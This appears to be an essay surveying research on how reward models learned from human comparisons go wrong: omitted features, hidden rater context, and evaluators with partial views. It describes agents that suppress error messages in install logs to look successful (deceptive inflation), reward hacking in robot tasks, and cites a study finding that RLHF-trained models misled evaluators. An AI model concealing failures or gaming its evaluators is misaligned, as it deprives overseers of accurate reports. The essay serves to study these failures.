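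Suppose a passenger is choosing between two car trips, and the measured features favour the first by 1 point. Comfort, which the model doesn't observe, is equally likely to favour either trip by 3 points. The passenger picks the first trip 98% of the time when comfort also favours it, and 12% of the time when comfort favours the second. The average is 55%, which in the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a difference of only 0.2 points rather than 1.

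*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) explains that leaving out a feature can make the others look weak because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. When the omitted feature has almost settled a choice, the others can barely change it, and the model averages over such cases. In the paper's example, a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every patient. Leaving out a strong patient feature that is independent of the treatment reduces the apparent multiplier to about 1.6.

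If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the reward model still ranks outcomes correctly, but the policy moves less in training. Shrinking the reward to a fifth has the same effect as making β, the penalty on leaving the starting policy, five times larger. The shrinkage can also differ between topics. If the omitted feature matters a lot for medical questions and hardly at all for recipes, the policy will move less on the medical questions.

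Both effects occur in the chatbot example. If the remainder is typically about one point of accuracy, a reward model trained on comparisons would give length a weight of about +0.4 instead of +0.7. A developer who later added accuracy and saw the weight on length change couldn't attribute the whole change to correlation. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* warns medical researchers about the same ambiguity.

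### Accurate reward models and failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how such errors affect behaviour in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, spoon-feeding a patient and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known true reward, then mixed random actions into its behaviour to produce runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to make 52,326 comparisons between these runs. They then trained a neural network on the comparisons to learn a reward, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. In the first experiment, the network's inputs included everything that the true reward depended on.

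| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models predicted preferences well, but the policies trained on them did badly. The learned rewards scored these failing policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training was not the cause. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6.

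The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high rewards in the training data. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the face from the front, so moving it forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured moving forward, and the robot carried the spoon past the patient's mouth and even behind the head.

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that merely accompanies what people want. It can also arise in the policy when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

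In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid a feature that mattered, the food, from the reward model but still based the preferences on it. The success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore feed the patient without seeing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn the right reward without information about the food.

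The weight that belonged on the unmeasured feature shifted to other features, much as the omitted-variable formula would suggest. The reward model put more weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two components of the robot's movement that were unrelated to the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

In the scratching task, the network received all the positions and forces that define a scratch but did not learn to combine them to detect one. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. A feature that a network could represent in principle may therefore still be missing in practice.

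Higher accuracy on new comparisons didn't reliably help either. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, and performance got even worse. They estimated the distance with another learned model, which gave the policy a second target to exploit. The result therefore doesn't show that the β penalty in language-model training would fail the same way.

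People's demonstrations can mislead a robot in the same way. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, twelve people guided a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop, but none for distance to the person. Some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. If someone later moved the laptop, avoiding it could bring the coffee closer to the person.

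Other paths took the shortest way around the person and ignored the laptop. None of the robot's features explained these paths, and its confidence in the laptop explanation was low across all twelve demonstrations together. When people gave the same lesson from a different starting position, the laptop explanation didn't fit at all. So the error depended on where the cup started, and more varied starting positions would have made it less likely.

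### Means mistaken for ends

When people compare short clips of behaviour, they often consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who sees a game character climb a ladder towards a key will like the clip because of the key, although the clip ends before the character reaches it. What would happen after the clip is an omitted feature, so the model learns to reward the character's visible position on the ladder instead.

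*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often. If she chose them for her health and dislikes the taste, the assistant would serve her better by looking for a healthier ice cream.

The usual training methods don't distinguish between these explanations. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares single steps and chooses by the long-run prospects of the states those steps lead to. With enough data, the reward learned for each state equals that state's long-run prospects plus a constant. If the person compares longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of long-run prospects and true reward.

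They show how damaging this can be with a three-state environment. The agent begins in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M, and from there the agent returns to the ordinary state.

Let the goal's reward M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step, the best possible. Suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone +5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, because people liked to see the agent there. Staying on the stone then earns 5 per step in learned reward, while moving on earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

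Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion of means with ends, however slight, produces this result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect trouble wherever a system can't reach the rewarding state often but can stay in a promising state indefinitely. An earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge* had both properties, and the agent stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key. They acknowledge that their exact definition of the confusion probably won't hold for real reward models, so the theorem explains how the failure happens but doesn't predict how common it is.

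### Pooling the choices of people who disagree

The missing feature may also belong to the person judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions they followed.

A hypothetical chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms students who needed the information.

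Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 point and 40% prefer answer B by 10 points. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The result would be the same if the minority preferred B by a thousand points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit.

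Real people choose less consistently, which can reveal how strongly they feel. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority picks A only 73% of the time because its preference is weak, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 44% of all comparisons, and the model correctly ranks B first. But if the majority prefers A by 3 points instead of 1, A wins 57% of comparisons and the model ranks it first, although B is still better on average by 2.2 points. Once both groups care enough to choose consistently, their choices reveal little about how much they care.

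With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others. If the model predicts a lower Borda count for an answer than the actual one, raising that answer's score reduces the training loss, so training stops only when the predicted and actual counts match for every answer. Answers with higher scores also have higher predicted Borda counts, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual Borda counts.

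The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that data are unlimited, and that the model can give each answer any score. Developers usually collect only a few comparisons for each question, so the result is an idealisation of what their reward models do.

Under Borda count, other answers can affect the ranking of A and B. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the 60% majority ranks the three A, B, C, while the minority ranks them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a count of 0.7. B is now ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. A supporter of B who thinks A is better than C could help B by claiming the opposite.

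Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, and that variation has an ordinary shape such as a bell curve. Borda count and the average then give the same ranking. They can differ when some answers divide people much more than others, as the grant information does.

### Learning a range of scores

To detect such answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version produces a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

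P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A's mean is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, the prediction falls to 74%. Training therefore widens the distribution of an answer that wins and loses more erratically than its mean would suggest.

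If the only available comparisons show A beating B 60% of the time, A may be slightly better with narrow distributions or much better with wide ones. The model needs more varied comparisons to distinguish these cases. Even when it correctly detects that an answer divides people, it can't identify who disagrees or why. If 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone picks the answer they prefer, A still has a higher mean than B.

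For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²).

An r² of 1 means that the visible features account for all the variation in scores, and lower values suggest that something is missing. The measure was tested on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. For the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined.

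A second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, produced r² values of 0.63 and 0.53 on the single objectives and 0.41 on the pooled data. Pooling lowered r² in both versions, but 0.53 was the pooled value in the first version and a single-objective value in the second. A developer who couldn't compare the pooled data with each objective separately would struggle to tell whether an r² of 0.53 indicated a missing feature.

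A system can also use the distributions to choose between answers. The ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The second distributional version did so for 32% when it scored answers by their means, but for only 13% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range. The distributional version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These figures cover choices between prepared answers, and a policy trained to exploit the reward models could find other answers.

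### How people compare options with missing attributes

Knowing something about one option but not the other can also distort people's own judgements. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional Commensurability and Cue Utilization in Comparative Judgment*, asked people to compare two students using one kind of score that both students had and other scores that only one of them had. People gave more weight to the shared score. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, found that consumers behaved similarly and also interpreted missing information in ways that favoured the option with the better shared attribute.

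A rater comparing two chatbot answers can see the length and tone of both but may have time to check the facts in only one. If raters give more weight to features they can compare across both answers, they will overweight length and tone, even if neither correlates with accuracy. The reward model would learn this error from the raters' choices, so fitting those choices more closely wouldn't correct it.

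The tendency can also produce choices that no reward model can represent. Suppose hotel X lists its location and price, Y its location and cleanliness, and Z its cleanliness and price. X has a better location than Y, Y is cleaner than Z, and Z is cheaper than X. Someone who compares each pair on the attribute both hotels list will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each hotel is chosen in one of its two comparisons, so a reward model gives all three the same score, as if the person had no preference, even though they chose firmly every time.

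### What debiasing methods need to know

The omitted-variable formula suggests two repairs. Developers can measure the omitted feature and add it to the model, which requires them to know what it is. Or they can make the slope zero by changing the included feature on its own. If raters compare an answer with a padded copy of itself, both are equally accurate, so the comparison shows only what people think of the extra length. Enough of these comparisons would move the learned weight towards −0.5. Developers would only need to suspect that the weight on length was wrong, even if they didn't know that accuracy or any other feature had been omitted.

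They would also need rewrites that change only length, which is hard because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may add new facts. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent methods that use altered examples. Two of them, RATE and RRM, work against traits that shouldn't affect the reward. RATE rewrites each answer twice to correct for imperfections in the rewriting, and RRM adds training examples that weaken the link between irrelevant traits and the reward. CROME adds examples that strengthen the effect of traits that should matter, so developers must decide which traits those are.

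A simpler approach penalises length until it no longer affects the reward. In our example, this moves the weight on length from +0.7 to 0, which stops the policy from padding its answers but does not reward brevity. The penalty also adds no weight to accuracy, so even if the weight on length were exactly right, the model still could not distinguish a true answer from a false one of the same length.

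Lu and colleagues try to avoid having to list the irrelevant traits. They collect four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer. Different answers to the same prompt should share what the prompt asked for, while habits such as wordiness should vary and average out. If the decoder reconstructs the prompt poorly, the answer probably strayed from the request. Their training method in effect subtracts a multiple of the reconstruction error from the usual reward.

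The decoder picked the original answer over a version with stylistic changes 87.7% of the time. Using its errors in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The reward model was built on a language model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The method assumes that irrelevant traits are independent of what the prompt asks for. That seems doubtful for length, since a request for a detailed essay calls for a long answer. Averaging also wouldn't remove a habit that all four answers share, and language models wrote at least three of them. Refusals are another problem because a safe refusal of a dangerous request can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the correction off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the other's by more than a set threshold.

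When Lu and colleagues used the decoder to tell the answers people preferred from the ones they rejected, it did no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the decoder provides information that preference labels don't. But it also means that the decoder couldn't detect whatever made people prefer one answer in those pairs. If that was accuracy, a relevant but false answer would pass the decoder's test as easily as a true one.

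## What if the people giving feedback cannot see the feature?

A rater who has no time to check an answer's facts may still care about accuracy more than anything else. Accuracy is then an unseen feature, so the rater chooses based on how accurate they guess each answer is, and training rewards whatever makes an answer seem more accurate.

### Feedback on how things look

Lang and colleagues work out what the standard recipe learns from such guesses. The evaluator scores an observation, such as a log file, by the reward they expect given what they believe happened:

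apparent reward = sum of (probability of each course of events × its true reward).

Suppose a log is consistent with two possible sequences of events, one with a reward of 1 and the other −5. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the log's apparent reward is −2, whichever one happened. A reward model trained on comparisons of such logs learns this apparent reward, and the policy learns to increase it.

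The evaluator overestimates work when its apparent reward is higher than its true reward, and underestimates it when the apparent reward is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, comparing the policy that training favours with the policy that has the highest true reward.

- Deceptive inflation: the favoured policy has a higher apparent reward, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
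- Overjustification: the favoured policy has a lower true reward, and the evaluator underestimates it by less on average.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

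Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, and training favours a worse policy over the truly best one, at least one of the two failures must occur. This follows from the definitions, because

apparent reward = true reward + overestimate − underestimate.

The favoured policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward, so the overestimate must have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk. The theorem holds whatever the agent's intentions, and it also applies to luck. In some of the paper's examples, an agent following the favoured policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck, although it controlled neither.

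### A log with no error message

One of their examples is an agent that installs software for a user who sees only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the install command to suppress any error message. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r points, because the user dislikes concealment. Suppose r is 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

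If a log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

| Policy | True reward | Apparent reward at 50% suspicion | Apparent reward at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

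At 50% suspicion, hiding errors earns 11 when the installation works and −2 when it fails, an average of 4.5. The evaluator overestimates this average by 1.5 points, and training selects hiding errors over the open installation, which is deceptive inflation. The open installation wins once suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), about 83% here. If users minded concealment more and r were 5, it would win once suspicion exceeded 50%.

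More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the driver, since trying openly is worth −2.5 on average. But at 90% suspicion, stopping has an apparent reward of −4.4, so the agent tries anyway, in the open, to show that it isn't hiding an attempt, which is overjustification. At 50% suspicion, it makes the same attempt and hides the errors. When the chance of success is below a third, no level of suspicion leads to the right choice, because stopping always leaves the suspicious log, while a hidden attempt leaves it only on failure and otherwise earns the credit for a success.

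In a companion example, an agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a mathematics library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A silent success adds 5 points, a failure subtracts 1, and a success that prints a long, tedious log adds only 4. With a 50% chance of success, the silent installation is best. But the evaluator also sees no message when the agent does nothing. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no message means NumPy is installed, doing nothing gets 4.5 points, so the agent learns to do nothing. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to produce the long log.

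These failures would disappear if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. The apparent reward of an agent that always hid its errors would then equal its true reward of 3, because the evaluator would know that every silent log meant a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In the standard recipe, evaluators also give their feedback before training changes the policy, so a 50% suspicion that a silent log hides a failure could be correct at the time and much too low afterwards.

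The examples are deliberately small, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces these failures. But Wen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in an experiment with people. Language models trained on human feedback misled evaluators with limited time or skill into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

### Can the true reward be recovered?

A learner with information about what evaluators believe might correct for their mistakes. If an evaluator approves of a robot's grasp because they think the hand is holding the ball, the learner can assign the reward to holding the ball rather than to blocking the camera. Lang and colleagues examine how well this would work with unlimited comparisons and exact information about the evaluator's beliefs.

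It is not enough in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the comparisons. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely and the average is 11, both could be worth 11, or success without suppression could be worth 1 and success with suppression 21. A learner that settled on the second pair would train the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues acknowledged in an online discussion of the paper that knowing the evaluator's score for every observation would not solve this problem.

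A change to the reward doesn't affect the feedback if the resulting changes in the values of courses of events average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation. If this is only true of a change that leaves every value the same, the feedback determines the true reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. The paper writes this general condition as ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, ker B contains the changes that average to zero, and im Γ contains the values that can be built by adding up rewards for individual states.

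The NumPy example satisfies the condition, even though its silent log could have come from either of two sequences of events. The learner can infer from logs without Python that a failed NumPy installation subtracts 1 point, so Python alone is worth 1 point more than Python followed by a failure. If the evaluator scores the silent log 5.5 points above the log with the failure, the silent log is worth 4.5 points more than Python alone. Since the evaluator was 90% sure that NumPy was there, a quiet success must add 4.5/0.9 = 5 points.

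This calculation depends on the 90% figure. Lang and colleagues prove that when the true reward can be recovered, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result. A learner that assumed 80% would put the value at 5.6. The theorem allows larger errors when the feedback is only weakly informative. If the evaluator were 10% sure and the learner assumed 20%, the learner would value NumPy at 2.5, half the true value.

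Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four settings, two from each example. The standard method failed in all four, and the corrected one found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the agent to hide errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck.

### What a model of human beliefs must contain

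Nobody assigns probabilities to every possible run of a complicated program. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check.) Their human belief model has four parts:

- the features the person cares about;
- how much of each feature a course of events really contains;
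- how much of it the person believes is there after seeing an observation;
- the feature weights that the learner is prepared to consider.

The person's scores depend on what they believe the features are, so the learner uses the scores and those beliefs to work out the weights, then applies the weights to the real features. The list of permitted weights can make up for missing data. In one of the paper's examples, a learner needs scores for four stories to find out how much a child likes scariness, moral lessons and two other features. If it already knows that the child's weights on scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite, three stories are enough.

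In another example, a reviewer scores several blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The reviewer gives that block, say, 3 points, all for being valid code. A learner that knows the reviewer missed the flaw can't tell from this score what weight flaws should have. Even a reward that favours flaws fits the feedback. A learner that wrongly assumes the reviewer saw the flaw will conclude that flaws don't matter, because the flaw didn't change the score.

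Lang and Forré show that adding one block whose flaw the reviewer notices resolves the ambiguity. If this otherwise identical block scores −5, a flaw must have a weight of −8, so the learner can lower the first block's score from 3 to −5. The reviewer only has to catch some of the flaws, but the belief model must be right about which ones the reviewer caught. If it wrongly assumes the reviewer noticed both flaws, the learner has to fit scores of 3 and −5 to the same features, so it averages them and gives a flaw a weight of −4.

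People's beliefs can also change while researchers are collecting feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines what labellers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) believe an agent can do. For example, someone may prefer a short path along a ledge if they think the robot is sure-footed, but a different path if they think it is clumsy. In the paper's human study, priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. A belief model fitted under one set of instructions may therefore be wrong under another.

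Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a substitute for the exact belief model is good enough if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of true rewards and feedback that the exact model can. A more general substitute is more likely to represent all these combinations, but it may leave ambiguity, since it leaves at least as much as the exact model does.

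To put this into practice, they suggest using a capable language model's internal features to describe what really happened. To imitate the person's beliefs, developers could prompt the same model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version of it. They ran no experiments, and say it is unclear whether such a prompt would change the model's internal features as well as its answers. The proposal also depends on the model being able to recognise flaws that people miss, and developers would need a way to check that it does.

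The problem is easiest to handle when the observation lacks some information, so that even a better judge could learn no more from it than a person could. Developers could then train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw and apply it to the full record afterwards. This prevents the reward model from attributing a person's approval to events the person never saw. The method still depends on the model judging the full record correctly after training only on partial ones.

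### When the learner cannot see the feature

The learner can also have only a partial view. A chatbot, for example, has the user's words and clicks but not the goals behind them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner in this position. The learner uses past interactions to estimate how the hidden state changes and what observations each state tends to produce. At every step, it combines these estimates with the history so far to calculate probabilities for the hidden state. It then calculates the features from those probabilities and fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's comparisons.

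Zolnouri and Cayci derive a three-part upper limit on the error in the learned reward. The first part comes from having a finite number of comparisons and vanishes as that number grows. The second comes from errors in the learner's model of how the hidden state behaves. The third is a bias from regularisation, a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons hardly distinguish some features. More comparisons reduce only the first part, so asking users to compare more answers can't correct a poor model of those users.

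They also show how errors in this picture build up over an interaction. After t steps, the expected distance between the learner's probabilities and the ones a perfect model would give is at most

c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

Here c grows with the errors in the learned model. κ_P measures how little the next hidden state depends on the current one. It is 1 if there is no dependence, and 0 if two states can lead to entirely different futures. κ_Φ similarly measures how much the observations produced by different states overlap. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c. If κ_P falls to 0.6, α reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the error may still stay small.

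The condition fits a hidden state that changes quickly and fairly randomly. It excludes a user whose goal stays fixed for a whole conversation, because κ_P is then 0 and α is at least 1. The bound compares the learner with a perfect model given the same observations, not with the truth. If the observations reveal almost nothing, the learner and the perfect model can agree closely while both leave what the user wants very uncertain. The analysis covers only the learned reward, not how a policy trained on it might exploit its errors.

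### Filling in a missing value

Zolnouri and Cayci's learner replaces a hidden value with its expectation, given everything it has observed. A simpler rule would use the overall average, and a harsher one would treat a missing value as a bad sign. The earlier chatbot example shows how these rules differ. Its true reward was −0.5 for every hundred words and +2 for every point of accuracy. Suppose that answers average 300 words and 6 points of accuracy, and that each extra hundred words usually goes with 0.6 more points. Suppose also that a fact-checker has seen neither a 300-word answer with an accuracy of 6 nor a copy of it padded to 800 words.

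| Accuracy the system uses | Score of the 300-word answer | Score of the padded copy |
|---|---|---|
| True value, 6 for both | 10.5 | 8 |
| Overall average, 6 for both | 10.5 | 8 |
| Expectation given length, 6 and 9 | 10.5 | 14 |
| Worst value, 0 for both | −1.5 | −4 |

On ordinary answers, the expectation given length is the most accurate of the three substitutes. But it relies on the same correlation that produced the omitted-variable bias, so a policy can exploit it by adding words. Using the overall average removes that advantage from padding, but it rewards an agent for avoiding the fact-checker, since an answer with an accuracy of 4 gains 4 points of reward if nobody checks it. Assuming the worst removes that incentive, but it ranks a sound answer that nobody could check below a checked answer with an accuracy of 1.

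The choice of rule should depend on why the value is missing. If a camera fails at random, the gap isn't evidence about what it would have recorded, so it is sensible to use the expected value given the other evidence. But the gap is evidence when the agent chooses what to show, and a good estimate must then account for the agent's choice not to show the value.

When a reward isn't linear in a hidden feature, the system should average the reward over the feature's possible values. Inserting the feature's expected value can give the wrong result, even if that expectation is correct. Suppose the reward penalises squared delay, and a hidden delay is equally likely to be 0 or 10 minutes. The expected penalty is 50, but inserting the expected delay of 5 minutes gives a penalty of 25.

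### Why silence can come to mean the worst

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how far an evaluator should take this reasoning. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They can prove it at no cost or stay silent, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If buyers assume that an unproven good has the average quality, 0.5, every seller above 0.5 does better by providing proof. The silent sellers then range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Once buyers realise this, sellers above 0.25 also provide proof, and the silent average falls to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.001. The process can't stop at any positive level, because the best of the silent sellers would always gain by revealing their quality. In the end buyers treat silence as a quality of 0, and every seller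 except the very worst has a reason to provide proof.

The argument depends on proof being free and impossible to fake, on sellers knowing their own quality and wanting a high price, and on buyers knowing all this. Small departures from these premises have large effects. If proof costs 0.1, sellers provide it only when their quality minus 0.1 exceeds the price they would get by staying silent. Sellers with quality below 0.2 then stay silent, and their goods are worth 0.1 on average. If proof is free but one seller in ten has none, regardless of quality, the average for silent sellers is about 0.24. If half of sellers have none, it is about 0.41, nearly the average for all goods. An evaluator who assumed the worst about silent sellers in that last case would mostly be punishing sellers who had no proof to give.

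### When an AI system chooses what its evaluator sees

Reinforcement learning satisfies the premise about motive, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely even if the system does not reason about its evaluator. The other premises hold only in some settings.

Proof takes little effort when the system can attach a source or a test result that the evaluator can check in a moment. In the NumPy example, proof loses a point because the only proof is a long log that the user doesn't want to read. The doctoral student's proof takes up most of a meeting. In such cases, a sceptical evaluator gets the evidence but has to put up with overjustification.

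Agents can't prove some facts about their work. The agent that rightly stops after installing the driver can't show that it didn't try CUDA and hide the failure, so scepticism only pushes it to try CUDA pointlessly. Developers could change this by recording every command in a log the agent can't control. Such a log would also satisfy the premise that nobody can fake the evidence, unlike an agent's own summary of its work or the results of tests it can edit.

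A language model may also not know whether its answer is right. In that case, its silence is more like that of a seller who has no proof than one who is hiding something, and penalizing every unproven claim could teach the model to avoid hard questions.

The repeated rounds in the argument need buyers who change their minds, and a reward model that developers train only once doesn't. If it scores silence at 0.5, a policy whose work is worth 0.3 can gain by hiding it throughout training. Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, or set a low value for missing evidence from the start. They shouldn't count on human raters to be sceptical without prompting. Kivetz and Simonson's consumers, for instance, interpreted missing information in favour of the option that already looked better.

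Finally, an evaluator has to know which evidence could exist. The user in Lang and colleagues' example can wonder about the missing CUDA message because the user knows the agent might have tried to install CUDA. A code reviewer who has never heard of a certain kind of security flaw will infer nothing from the absence of a test for it.

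## Should a feature without evidence get zero weight?

The zero-weight default gives no weight to any feature without evidence. The effect is the same as when a code reviewer overlooks a security flaw they have never heard of, except that the default is deliberate. No other rule is simpler, and there is a serious argument for using it.

### The argument for zero

The argument for zero weight is that, without evidence, a weight of +3 is as likely as a weight of −3, and likewise for any other size. The positive and negative possibilities cancel, so the expected weight is zero. Since a system should maximise expected reward, it should act as if the weight were zero.

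The final step works because the reward is linear in its weights. Averaging the reward over the possible weights then gives the same result as using the average weight:

E[wᵀφ] = E[w]ᵀφ.

If strange tiles are either all worth +3 or all worth −3, with equal probability, five tiles are worth +15 or −15, which averages to 0. Five tiles at the average weight of 0 are also worth 0.

This remains true for long sequences of actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with an uncertain model of the world, points out that a policy's total return is linear in the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that a planner unsure of the reward does best on average by optimising the mean reward, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of their result. So a robot that is certain the tiles are worth nothing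 will choose the same routes as one that considers +3 and −3 equally likely.

The result holds only when the unknown quantity is a weight on a feature. Suppose a 15 kg robot crosses a floor that is equally likely to have a limit of 10 kg or 30 kg. Using the average limit of 20 kg, we would predict no damage, but the robot has an even chance of cracking the floor. A neural network's reward isn't linear in the numbers that training adjusts, so the result doesn't justify setting one of them to zero either.

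The robot must also have no chance to learn the weight before it acts. If tiles are worth either +3 or −3, Route A averages −10 and Route B scores −14, so the robot takes A. If it could learn the weight first, it would take A and score +5 when tiles are worth +3, and take B and score −14 when they are worth −3, for an average of −4.5. Learning the weight would therefore gain the uncertain robot 5.5 points on average, while a robot already certain of the weight would expect to gain nothing.

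### Countless features, most of them irrelevant

The practical argument for zero is that a designer could never gather evidence for the weight of every feature. A delivery robot could measure its distance to every object in the building, the colour of each door and the number of people wearing hats, but almost none of this matters.

Guessing the weights would be worse than ignoring the features. Suppose a hundred irrelevant features each get a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 at random, and each can change by one unit. On a typical route the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 1 point. But if a planner finds a route where every error raises the score, that route gains 10 undeserved points, enough to make a ten-minute detour look worthwhile.

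Merker and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to their simulated table. The number of possible sets of neglected features doubles with each added feature, so going from four features to eight raised it from 16 to 256. They therefore had GPT-5.2 remove the features that seemed irrelevant to the task.

In their follow-up, Merker and colleagues prompt the language model to call a feature relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and irrelevant if that is unclear. This instruction makes zero weight the default. A rare but serious hazard could be called irrelevant, since ignoring it would usually do no harm.

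### Are both signs equally likely?

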